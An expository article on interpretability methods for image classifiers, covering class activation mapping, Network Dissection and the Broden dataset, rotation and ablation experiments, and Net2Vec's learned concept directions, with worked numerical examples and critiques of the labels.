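# Interpretable Basis Decomposition and related methods for matching network units to human concepts

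## Units, directions and subspaces in an image classifier

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) is a method for explaining the decisions of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "bedroom" or "ostrich". These classifiers are neural networks that turn the picture into several hundred or several thousand internal numbers and compute the class from those. Training determines what each number stands for. IBD and related methods take a trained network and try to match its internal numbers with concepts, which are visual properties that people can name and label in pictures, such as "bed", "wheel" or "striped". The methods differ in whether they match a concept to one internal number, a weighted combination of many, or a whole family of combinations. This choice is geometric and depends on how the last steps of a classifier work.

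### From a picture to a class score

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer slides a set of small filters, which are lists of weights, over the output of the layer before it. At every position, the network multiplies each weight by the input value underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is a common activation function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) gives the result as max(w·x, 0), where x is the patch of input and w the filter. Each filter produces one number per position, and these numbers form a coarse map of the image. A *unit*, or channel, is one filter together with its map, and the numbers in the map are the unit's activations.

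*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of networks called ResNets. The 18-layer version takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a map of 7 by 7 positions. (Versions with 50 or more layers have 2,048 units on the same grid.) One can read this layer's output unit by unit, as 512 maps, or position by position, as 49 lists of 512 numbers. Each list is an *activation vector* and describes one region of the picture.

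Next the network averages each unit's map over the 49 positions. This step, called global average pooling, produces a single activation vector a with 512 entries. Lin and colleagues proposed it to replace the fully connected layers that earlier designs placed on top of the grid. Those layers had many weights and tended to overfit the training images, whereas averaging has no weights to train.

The final layer holds a *class weight vector* w_k for each class k, with one weight per unit, and a constant b_k called the bias. The score of class k is

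w_k·a + b_k

where the dot means: multiply each unit's activation by its weight and add up the products. A last function, the softmax, converts the scores of all classes into probabilities without changing their order. The score is therefore a plain sum, and a plain sum can be split into parts with nothing lost. This is the main reason why so much of the work on labelling concepts concentrates on the last layer.

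### Heatmaps, and what they leave open

Averaging and weighting can be done in either order without changing the total. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to locate the evidence for a class in a picture. They applied w_k to the activation vector at each position before pooling, which gave a small grid of numbers whose average is w_k·a. They then enlarged the grid to the size of the picture to make a heatmap. This technique is called class activation mapping (CAM). They set the bias to zero because they found that it hardly affected classification.

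The maps contain information about where objects are. The best CAM network was trained without object outlines, yet its top-5 localisation error on the ImageNet challenge test set was 37.1%, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with full supervision. But CAM only works on networks in which pooling and one linear layer directly follow the last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild AlexNet and VGG, another standard network, to meet this requirement, and most of the rebuilt networks lost one or two points of classification accuracy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removes the restriction by replacing each weight in w_k with a gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with the unit's activations, averaged over the grid. It then sets the negative values of the map to zero. The method works without retraining on networks that have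 further layers after the convolutional ones.

A heatmap only partly explains a single decision. It may highlight the bed in a picture of a bedroom, but the evidence there could be the shape of the bed, the pattern of the blanket or the pillow. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues distinguish heatmaps from work that identifies the concepts each part of a network detects. Knowing these concepts isn't enough to explain a particular decision. If a unit responds only to lamps, for example, the label "lamp" doesn't show whether lamps contributed to the answer "bedroom". The unit's contribution to the score is its activation times its weight for that class, and the weight may be close to zero or negative, so explaining the prediction requires both the label and the weight.

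### Two units in numbers

In a small example network, the last convolutional layer has two units and a grid of four positions, and the class "bedroom" has the weight vector w = (3, 1) and a bias of 1. The second and third columns of the table give invented activations and the heatmap computed from them.

| Position | Activations of units 1 and 2 | Heatmap value | Same activations, rotated | Heatmap value with rotated weights |
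|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | (4, 0) | 12 | (2.4, −3.2) | 12 |
| top right | (2, 2) | 8 | (2.8, −0.4) | 8 |
| bottom left | (0, 2) | 2 | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 |
| bottom right | (2, 0) | 6 | (1.2, −1.6) | 6 |
| average | (2, 1) | 7 | (2, −1) | 7 |

The pooled vector is a = (2, 1). The score for "bedroom" is 3·2 + 1·1 + 1 = 8, and 6 of those 8 points come from unit 1.

A *direction* is a weighted combination of units, written as a vector. For example, q = (0.6, 0.8) weights two units in the ratio 3 to 4. The dot product of q with an image's activation vector a measures how strongly the image activates this direction. For a = (2, 1), it is q·a = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A single unit is also a direction; unit 1 is (1, 0). A *basis* is a set of directions from which every activation vector can be built in exactly one way. The two units form one basis of the plane, and the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8,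 0.6) form another. The directions in each basis are perpendicular and have length 1, and a *rotation* turns the first basis into the second.

The fourth column of the table shows the same activations measured along the new pair of directions. Measuring the weight vector along these directions too changes its coordinates from (3, 1) to (2.6, −1.8), but the score and every number in the heatmap stay the same.

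Suppose labelled pictures had shown that q is the direction for "bed". The multiple of q closest to the bedroom weight vector (3, 1) is 2.6q = (1.56, 2.08), and the part left over, (1.44, −1.08), is the *residual*. For the picture in the table, "bed" contributes 2.6·2 = 5.2 points and the residual contributes 1.8, which again adds up to 7. IBD splits class weight vectors in the same way, but with hundreds of candidate concepts instead of one. Even in this small example, the residual's share depends on what it is divided by. It is 26% of this picture's score before the bias, 48% of the heatmap value at the top left position, and 32% of the squared length of the weight vector.

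The multiples of q form a line through the origin, which is a *subspace* of dimension one. A subspace contains every combination of some set of directions, and its dimension is the number of those directions that are independent, meaning that none of them can be built from the others. Ten independent directions in a layer of 512 units span a subspace of dimension ten, and most weight vectors will lie partly outside it, leaving a residual.

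The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. If the rows are the class weight vectors (3, 1) for "bedroom" and (6, 2) for "hotel room", the matrix has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. Adding (1, −3) to an activation vector would change neither score, because neither class's weight vector has a component in that direction. A third class with the weights (0, 1) would raise the rank to 2.

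### Why accuracy cannot choose the axes

The rotation argument also applies to layers with more than two units, and when the rest of the network is nonlinear. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the general form. Let f(x) be the output of some layer for the image x, let g be everything the network does afterwards, and let Q be a rotation. Suppose we replace the layer's output with Qf(x), and replace g with a function that undoes the rotation and then applies g. The new network gives the same answer as the old one on every image, but its units are mixtures of the old units. If unit 40 used to respond to lamps, it has been replaced by a blend of all the old units. Both networks have the same test accuracy, so test accuracy cannot be used to determine which set of axes is the meaningful one.

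Coordinates can be changed even more freely before a linear layer. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) states that any invertible change of coordinates, including stretching, leaves the scores the same if the layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. For example, no score changes if the activations of unit 1 are multiplied by ten and its weights are divided by ten. Stretching does change lengths and angles, so it would alter a figure based on the length of a vector, such as the 32% above, while a rotation would not.

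This argument considers what later layers can do with the activations, but not how the activations are produced. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) starts from a network of two linear layers without activation functions, where the unit axes are arbitrary and any unit could stand for any feature. Real networks apply a ReLU to each unit separately, and no ReLU can produce the negative entry in the table's rotated average, (2, −1). The unit axes are therefore special, even though later layers could do without them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a "privileged basis" and notes that they encourage features to line up with units but don't guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides evidence that the activation function is responsible. It describes networks with new activation functions that single out other directions,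 and their activations clustered around those directions instead of around the units. This is a good reason to look at single units first, but only experiments can show whether they match human concepts.

### The question before 2017

Early experiments disagreed about whether individual units are more meaningful than other directions. Researchers usually studied a unit by running many images through the network and looking at the ones that activated it most. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) did the same for random directions, first in a network trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet on photographs. The top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a unit. One random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, and another picked out digits with a round stroke at the top. The paper concluded that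 meaning resides in "the space, rather than the individual units". If so, labelling units one by one is a waste of effort, since any other set of axes would work equally well.

A year later Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported single units that responded to recognizable objects. They trained a network of AlexNet's design on 2.4 million pictures from 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, labeled only by scene. For each unit, workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw the 60 image regions that activated it most, described the common theme in their own words, and marked the regions that did not fit. The task included three decoy images to identify careless workers. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions. Of the 256 units in pool5, the last convolutional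 layer after pooling, 115 detected no object. Among the rest, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each of the six a different type of lamp. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appears in pictures (0.54), as one would expect if the network had formed the detectors because they help with its task.

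*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) found that most object classes were spread over dozens of units, rather than confined to one unit or spread evenly over the whole layer. It objected to judging a unit by its top images, because even if the ten strongest all show cats, one still does not know how the unit responds to the thousands of other cats. A true cat detector has to fire on nearly all cats and on little else. By this stricter test, a layer of 256 units had detectors for only a few classes, among them bicycles, people, cars and cats. The paper also counted how many units a simple classifier needs to reach 90% of the performance it has with all 256. It needed 15 for "person", 100 for "cow" and "sofa", and around 30 to 40 for most classes.

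Layer depth may explain some of the disagreement. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) examined the fully connected layers that follow pool5 in AlexNet-style networks and found many units that responded to a mix of unrelated things; one synthesised image merged a yellow dog with a bathtub. A larger problem is that neither of the two opposed studies had independent raters score both units and random directions, which would have decided between them. Szegedy and colleagues compared units with random directions but judged the results by eye, without a score or independent raters, while the scene study used raters and counts but didn't test random directions.

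*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) later stated the alternatives as two hypotheses. The first is that a typical direction in the space is interpretable, and units are interpretable only because they are directions like any other. The second is that interpretable directions are rare, and training has aligned them with the units. If the first hypothesis is right, rotating a layer should not change how many of its units match a concept, although it may change which concepts they match. If the second is right, the number should fall. Counting the matches for hundreds of units, before and after the rotation, requires a way to score a unit against a concept without a person looking at each one.

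## Network Dissection labels single units, 2017 to 2020

Network Dissection scores a unit by treating it as a crude segmentation program, one that marks which pixels of a picture belong to a given object. The method enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels where the map exceeds a threshold. People have already outlined concepts, such as lamps, in a large collection of pictures. A computer measures how much the marked pixels overlap with these outlines, for every unit and every concept. The network needs no further training, so Bau and colleagues only run the pictures through it and record the activations.

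### Broden

The method requires a *probe dataset*, a set of pictures with concept labels used to explain a network and usually different from its training set. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, which has 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Average pictures per concept | Concepts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
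| colour | 59,250 | 11 | assigned by a program |
| material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

(The counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to several categories.)

Bau and colleagues merged the collections by combining synonyms, ignoring positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluding 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car". A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in one of the original collections is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Most labels cover only the pixels of the thing they name, but scene and texture labels cover the whole picture. A concept needs only ten pictures to be included, so the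 scores for scenes are based on much less evidence than the scores for colours.

### From activations to a label

For each unit k, the method finds the threshold T_k that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions across all pictures. On a 14 by 14 grid this averages about one position per picture, but a unit that responds to something rare will exceed its threshold many times in a few pictures and never in the others. Because each unit has its own threshold, multiplying its activations by ten leaves the marked pixels unchanged. Stretching a layer's coordinates therefore cannot change a unit's label, but rotating them can.

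The next step enlarges the unit's map to the resolution of the concept labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid positions with blends of the neighbouring values. The pixels at which the enlarged map reaches T_k form the unit's mask M_k(x) for picture x. The pixels that people have labelled with concept c form a second mask, L_c(x). The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU) of the two masks, added up over the dataset:

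IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here |·| counts pixels, and the sums run over all pictures with at least one label from the same category as c. This restriction is needed because the five collections label different things. A picture from the texture collection may show a lamp that nobody outlined, and including that picture would unfairly lower a lamp unit's score.

A unit counts as a detector for concept c if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the label with the highest score. Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten lamp units add one to the count.

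A unit can have an IoU only just above the 0.04 threshold and still fire mostly on the concept. Suppose that, over the whole dataset, a unit fires on 500 pixels, a concept covers 6,000, and the two overlap on 300. The union has 500 + 6,000 − 300 = 6,200 pixels and the IoU is 300/6,200 = 0.048, so the unit counts as a detector although it covers only 5% of the concept. But 60% of the pixels on which the unit fires show the concept, which is a high proportion if the concept fills only a small part of the pictures. The IoU is low mainly because the unit fires on far fewer pixels than the concept covers. Even if all 500 pixels lay inside the concept, the IoU would be only 500/6,000 = 0.083.

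The fixed threshold of 0.5% limits the IoU for every common concept. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers a larger fraction c, they can overlap on at most 0.5% of the pixels and their union is at least c, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/c. This maximum is 0.25 for a concept that covers 2% of the pixels and 0.05 for one that covers 10%. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, the maximum is below 0.04 and no unit can count as a detector, however reliably it responds. Colours come close to this, because every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels and has a maximum IoU of 0.055. For the other categories the maximum is approximate, because the sums used to compute the IoU leave out some pictures and the unit may fire on more or less than 0.5% of the rest. An IoU of 0.05 can therefore be close to the maximum for one concept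 but far below it for another.

The threshold also affects which label a unit gets. In the longer paper on the method, Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4%. Thresholds below 0.5% missed some objects, and looser ones gave more units generic labels such as colours and textures. One unit was sensitive to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both was "brown". They chose 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts. A Network Dissection label therefore describes a unit's strongest responses. The unit's moderate responses also enter the class score, and they may follow something else.

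### Comparison with labels written by people

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They took the phrases people had written for each unit in the 2014 scene study and treated a unit as interpretable if other raters agreed with its phrase. Raters on Mechanical Turk then saw 15 pictures with the unit's most active regions highlighted and answered whether a given phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, and the raters did not know which.

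| Layer | Interpretable units | Human-written labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Both columns show percentages of the interpretable units only. At conv5, the last convolutional layer, 71% of the 194 interpretable units is about 138 units, or 54% of the whole layer.

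The automatic labels did worst in the early layers, where units respond to simple patterns for which Broden has few words. In the longer paper, raters accepted 86% of Network Dissection's scene labels and 75% of its object labels at conv5, but only 39% of its texture labels. They accepted 96% of the human-written labels for the same texture units, so people could describe these units, and the problem probably lies in Broden's 47 texture words. Sometimes the automatic and human labels describe the same pattern at different levels of abstraction, as when the algorithm labeled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" and people wrote "horizontal lines".

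This check can accept a label that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats, for which the correct label is "pet". Raters who see only the unit's top pictures would also accept "animal", because those pictures all show animals and don't include the bears and flamingos that leave the unit inactive. IoU also counts pictures that leave the unit inactive, so in a set of six animal pictures, three of them of pets, "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5.

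Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 such measures through two tests. One deletes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds labels so that the concept becomes too broad. A reliable measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed, including IoU. Judging a unit by its top pictures failed, so in this respect IoU is stricter than the human check that Bau and colleagues used to validate it. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and a high IoU can still produce an odd label. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit in a ResNet18 trained on scenes whose high-scoring concepts included "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", although these had little visual similarity to the pictures that activated the unit most. The paper compares IoU with AUC, which measures how reliably pictures with the concept activate the unit more than pictures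 without it, but AUC is among the measures that failed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues.

### The rotation experiment

With an automatic score, Bau and colleagues could count a layer's detectors before and after a rotation. A drop would suggest that interpretable directions are rare and that training has aligned them with the units.

Bau et al. (2017) used the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. They applied the same rotation, drawn uniformly at random, to every activation vector. They then ran Network Dissection on the 256 new coordinates as if they were units, and found 80% fewer unique detectors than among the original units.

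They also applied the rotation gradually, using fractional powers Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the layer unchanged and α = 1 gives the full rotation. The number of unique detectors fell as α grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and the other on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks, and it fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

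To show that a network can learn to use the rotated coordinates, Zhou and colleagues froze the scene network up to pool5, the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the three layers above it from scratch. Retraining raised the network's accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original coordinates and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotation removed most of the detectors, but accuracy after retraining was only 0.2 percentage points lower.

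The experiment also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions as meaningful as units when they judged top images by eye. Zhou and colleagues searched the rotated layer for the best "head" detector. Its top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Agrawal and colleagues had already seen this weakness in judging a unit by its top images.

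Random directions are a weak baseline, though. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction of length 1 typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16 in magnitude, so even a perfect lamp unit would contribute little to it. The result shows that units match concepts better than random mixtures do, but leaves open whether they match better than the best mixture one could find. Methods that learn a combination of units for each concept make that comparison possible. Bau and colleagues noted earlier evidence that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units.

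### What changes the number of detectors

Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five kinds of network. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, whose pictures usually centre on one object. A scene contains several objects, so object detectors are more useful for recognising scenes.

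The ranking of the architectures partly reflects their size, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. The last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, while AlexNet's has 256. Zhou and colleagues list this effect of layer size among the biases of their method. Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units puts VGG first.

Network Dissection also tests the effect of layer width by replacing AlexNet's fully connected layers with global average pooling and tripling conv5 from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number. The paper suggests that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more.

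The training task also affects which concepts units detect. Self-supervised networks learn without human labels, for example by rearranging the pieces of a picture or predicting the sounds that go with it. They developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, as expected if units form for whatever the task requires. Some units also change concepts when the task changes. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept. Many of the others switched to something that looked similar. For example, one unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls.

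When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, the number of detectors fell significantly, whereas greater width had increased it. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training to keep them in a steady range, and it makes deep networks easier to train. Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more freely during training, which would reduce the number of detectors much as their random rotation did. Batch normalisation does not always prevent detectors from forming, since ResNets use it throughout and had the highest count. Three further training runs of AlexNet from different random starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors.

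### Objections to the labels

Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that Network Dissection is much weaker evidence than it appears. In his account, a part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and removing it takes away the concept's role in the prediction.

On the first condition, he objects that even the best examples in the original paper reach an IoU of only about 30% and that Bau and colleagues do not justify the cut-off of 0.04. Only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass this cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Other concepts match many units, as many as 37 for "airplane".

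He is right about the cut-off. Bau and colleagues defend it by reporting that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. This is a good defence of the comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular unit deserves its label. The 30% figure is less damaging than he suggests. He reads it as a 30% match between the unit and the concept, but for many concepts the 0.5% threshold would keep even a perfect unit below that level. Programs built for segmentation also score low on IoU. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaced Broden's human labels with the output of a segmentation network whose own mean IoU on objects was only 23.4%.

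Units may lack labels for several reasons. Zhou and colleagues point out that Broden lacks some concepts that are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. A unit may also respond to something narrower than any Broden concept, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and then score poorly on "chair", so later methods give units labels made of several concepts. Later tests also found that labels can change with a different probe dataset. A group of units may represent a concept that none of them detects alone, which Network Dissection cannot find because it scores units one at a time. The 37 airplane units are a problem only for the view that each concept has a single unit. Zhou and colleagues observed that detectors for the same object within one network respond to different visual appearances, so the 37 units could respond to airplanes that look different.

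Another objection is that calling a unit a "detector" overstates how well it identifies an object. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors. They measured each unit's hit rate, the share of pictures of the object that activate the unit above some threshold, and its false-alarm rate, the share of other pictures that do the same. The units had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. They conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

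One unit in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues looks like a counterexample. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes has an IoU of 9.0% with "airplane". Its peak activation separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 ImageNet classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of other pictures correctly rejected. If those two rates were equal, the unit would fire on about 14% of the pictures without an airplane. With 998 other classes of similar size, false alarms would outnumber hits by more than 80 to 1. So the unit carries a lot of information about airplanes, but its firing is not enough to conclude that a picture shows one. The two studies are compatible, and they suggest treating the label as the name of what a unit responds to most strongly, without assuming that the unit could recognise the object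 by itself.

### Removing units from the network

Freiesleben's second condition concerns a unit's effect on the prediction. A high IoU cannot establish this effect, since later layers may give the unit little weight. An *ablation* study tests for it by switching the unit off, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring how the network's performance changes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They compared the damage from removing a unit with the unit's *class selectivity*,

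(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing a unit was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm than removing others. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units had no more effect than removing unselective ones. Batch normalisation made units in the CIFAR-10 networks less selective and made the networks more robust to the removal of units. Morcos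 and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

This result is limited evidence about Network Dissection, because class selectivity is different from responding to a concept. A unit that detects lamps will respond in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, so it may have low class selectivity and a high IoU with "lamp". Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their result may not carry over to it. They also averaged damage over all classes, which hides a large loss in a few of them.

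*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured how removing single units affects accuracy on each class, using AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and on 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds from conv5 of the scene AlexNet reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Overall accuracy changes little because it is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

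More than half of the units in conv5, when removed alone, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. For each class, Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, always choosing the unit whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. On average, class accuracy fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

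Picking the worst of 365 classes for every unit will always turn up some large losses by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with random directions, by randomly rotating the layer's activations, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit caused a larger maximum loss in a single class than removing a random direction did. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The unit axes thus differ from random directions in their effect on individual classes as well as in their match with concepts.

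To test the link between labels and effects more directly, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class removing a unit would harm most, given only the unit's IoU scores with all concepts. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. Its predictions were correct for 38.67% of the units, with 365 classes to choose from, so a unit's concept scores contain information about its function. Predictions based on class selectivity were about as accurate, at 38.08%.

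When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout, which switches off random units during training, to whole units of conv5, the largest losses from removing single units became much smaller and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units. The network seems to have spread its information over many units because it could not rely on any one of them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered for most classes, others for specific classes, and some for none.

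Freiesleben finds the study by Zhou and colleagues unconvincing. He puts the typical loss in class performance at around 8% and treats the waterfall unit as an extreme case. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. But this is a guess, and the losses of more than 40 points after removing ten units suggest that groups of units supporting the same class can matter a great deal.

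The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues examined such groups in the VGG-16 scene network, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. It labelled the units with Network Dissection, using 1,825 concepts and a threshold of 1% instead of 0.5%. The looser threshold doubles the IoU ceiling for common concepts while the IoU cut-off stays at 0.04, so the detector counts can't be compared with those from 2017. The units matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

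For each kind of scene, Bau and colleagues ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling that scene from all others. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this two-way task. They ranked the units on the training pictures and measured the results on separate validation pictures, so that the choice of units could not inflate the drop in accuracy. For ski resorts, the four most important units were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

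| Units of the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resort against all other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. These results answer the objection that the units have little effect on the prediction, and they are much stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy from removing any single unit.

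This experiment does not quite meet Freiesleben's condition, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by importance, not by label. The labels of the top four units for the ski resort class make sense, and units that are important for many classes tend to have higher IoU scores. But a test of the labels would choose units by label and then predict the effect of removing them.

Bau and colleagues also ran this kind of test on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces pictures instead of classifying them. In a GAN trained on photographs of churches, they switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them.

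*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a similar test on recognition networks, using groups of units chosen by what they respond to. Removing face-selective units impaired recognition most for the categories that had activated those units most strongly, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in performance. Silencing face-selective units in the first five layers also sharply reduced the response to faces in the sixth.

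## Net2Vec and concept activation vectors label directions, 2018

The rotation experiment compared single units only with random mixtures of units, which are a weak baseline. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained a mixture for each concept and compared it with the best single unit. They expected the mixtures to do better, because a network may need to represent far more concepts than a layer has units. At about the same time, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) also matched concepts with directions, but they did so to find out whether a concept influences the class score.

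### How Net2Vec learns a direction

Fong and Vedaldi left the network unchanged and learned one weight per unit for each Broden concept. They trained the weights on one part of Broden and tested them on another. Most of their experiments used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

The first task is segmentation, for the 682 concepts with pixel labels. Each unit keeps its threshold T_k from Network Dissection. At every position a unit counts as 1 if its activation A_k is above the threshold and as 0 otherwise, and the mask for the concept is

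M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A position belongs to the concept if M exceeds 1/2, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. If only one weight is non-zero and positive, the mask is that of a single unit, so IoU can compare the two directly.

The second task is classification, or deciding whether a picture contains the concept. Fong and Vedaldi averaged each unit's activations over the grid, without a threshold, and trained weights and a bias on the averages. This task covers 1,189 concepts. Half of the test pictures contain the concept, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. To test how well a few units do, they kept the F units with the largest weights in absolute value and trained new weights for those alone.

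| AlexNet layer | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit, segmentation | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| The same, classification | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Concepts whose positive weights correlate significantly with the units' own IoU | 47.3% | 69.1% | 81.1% | 79.1% | 82.5% |

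The first two rows would be 100% if training were perfect, since a combination can always put all its weight on the best unit. Most of the exceptions were concepts that had few training pictures or covered less than 1% of the picture. The third row shows that in the later layers, a unit that segments a concept well by itself usually also gets a large weight in the combination.

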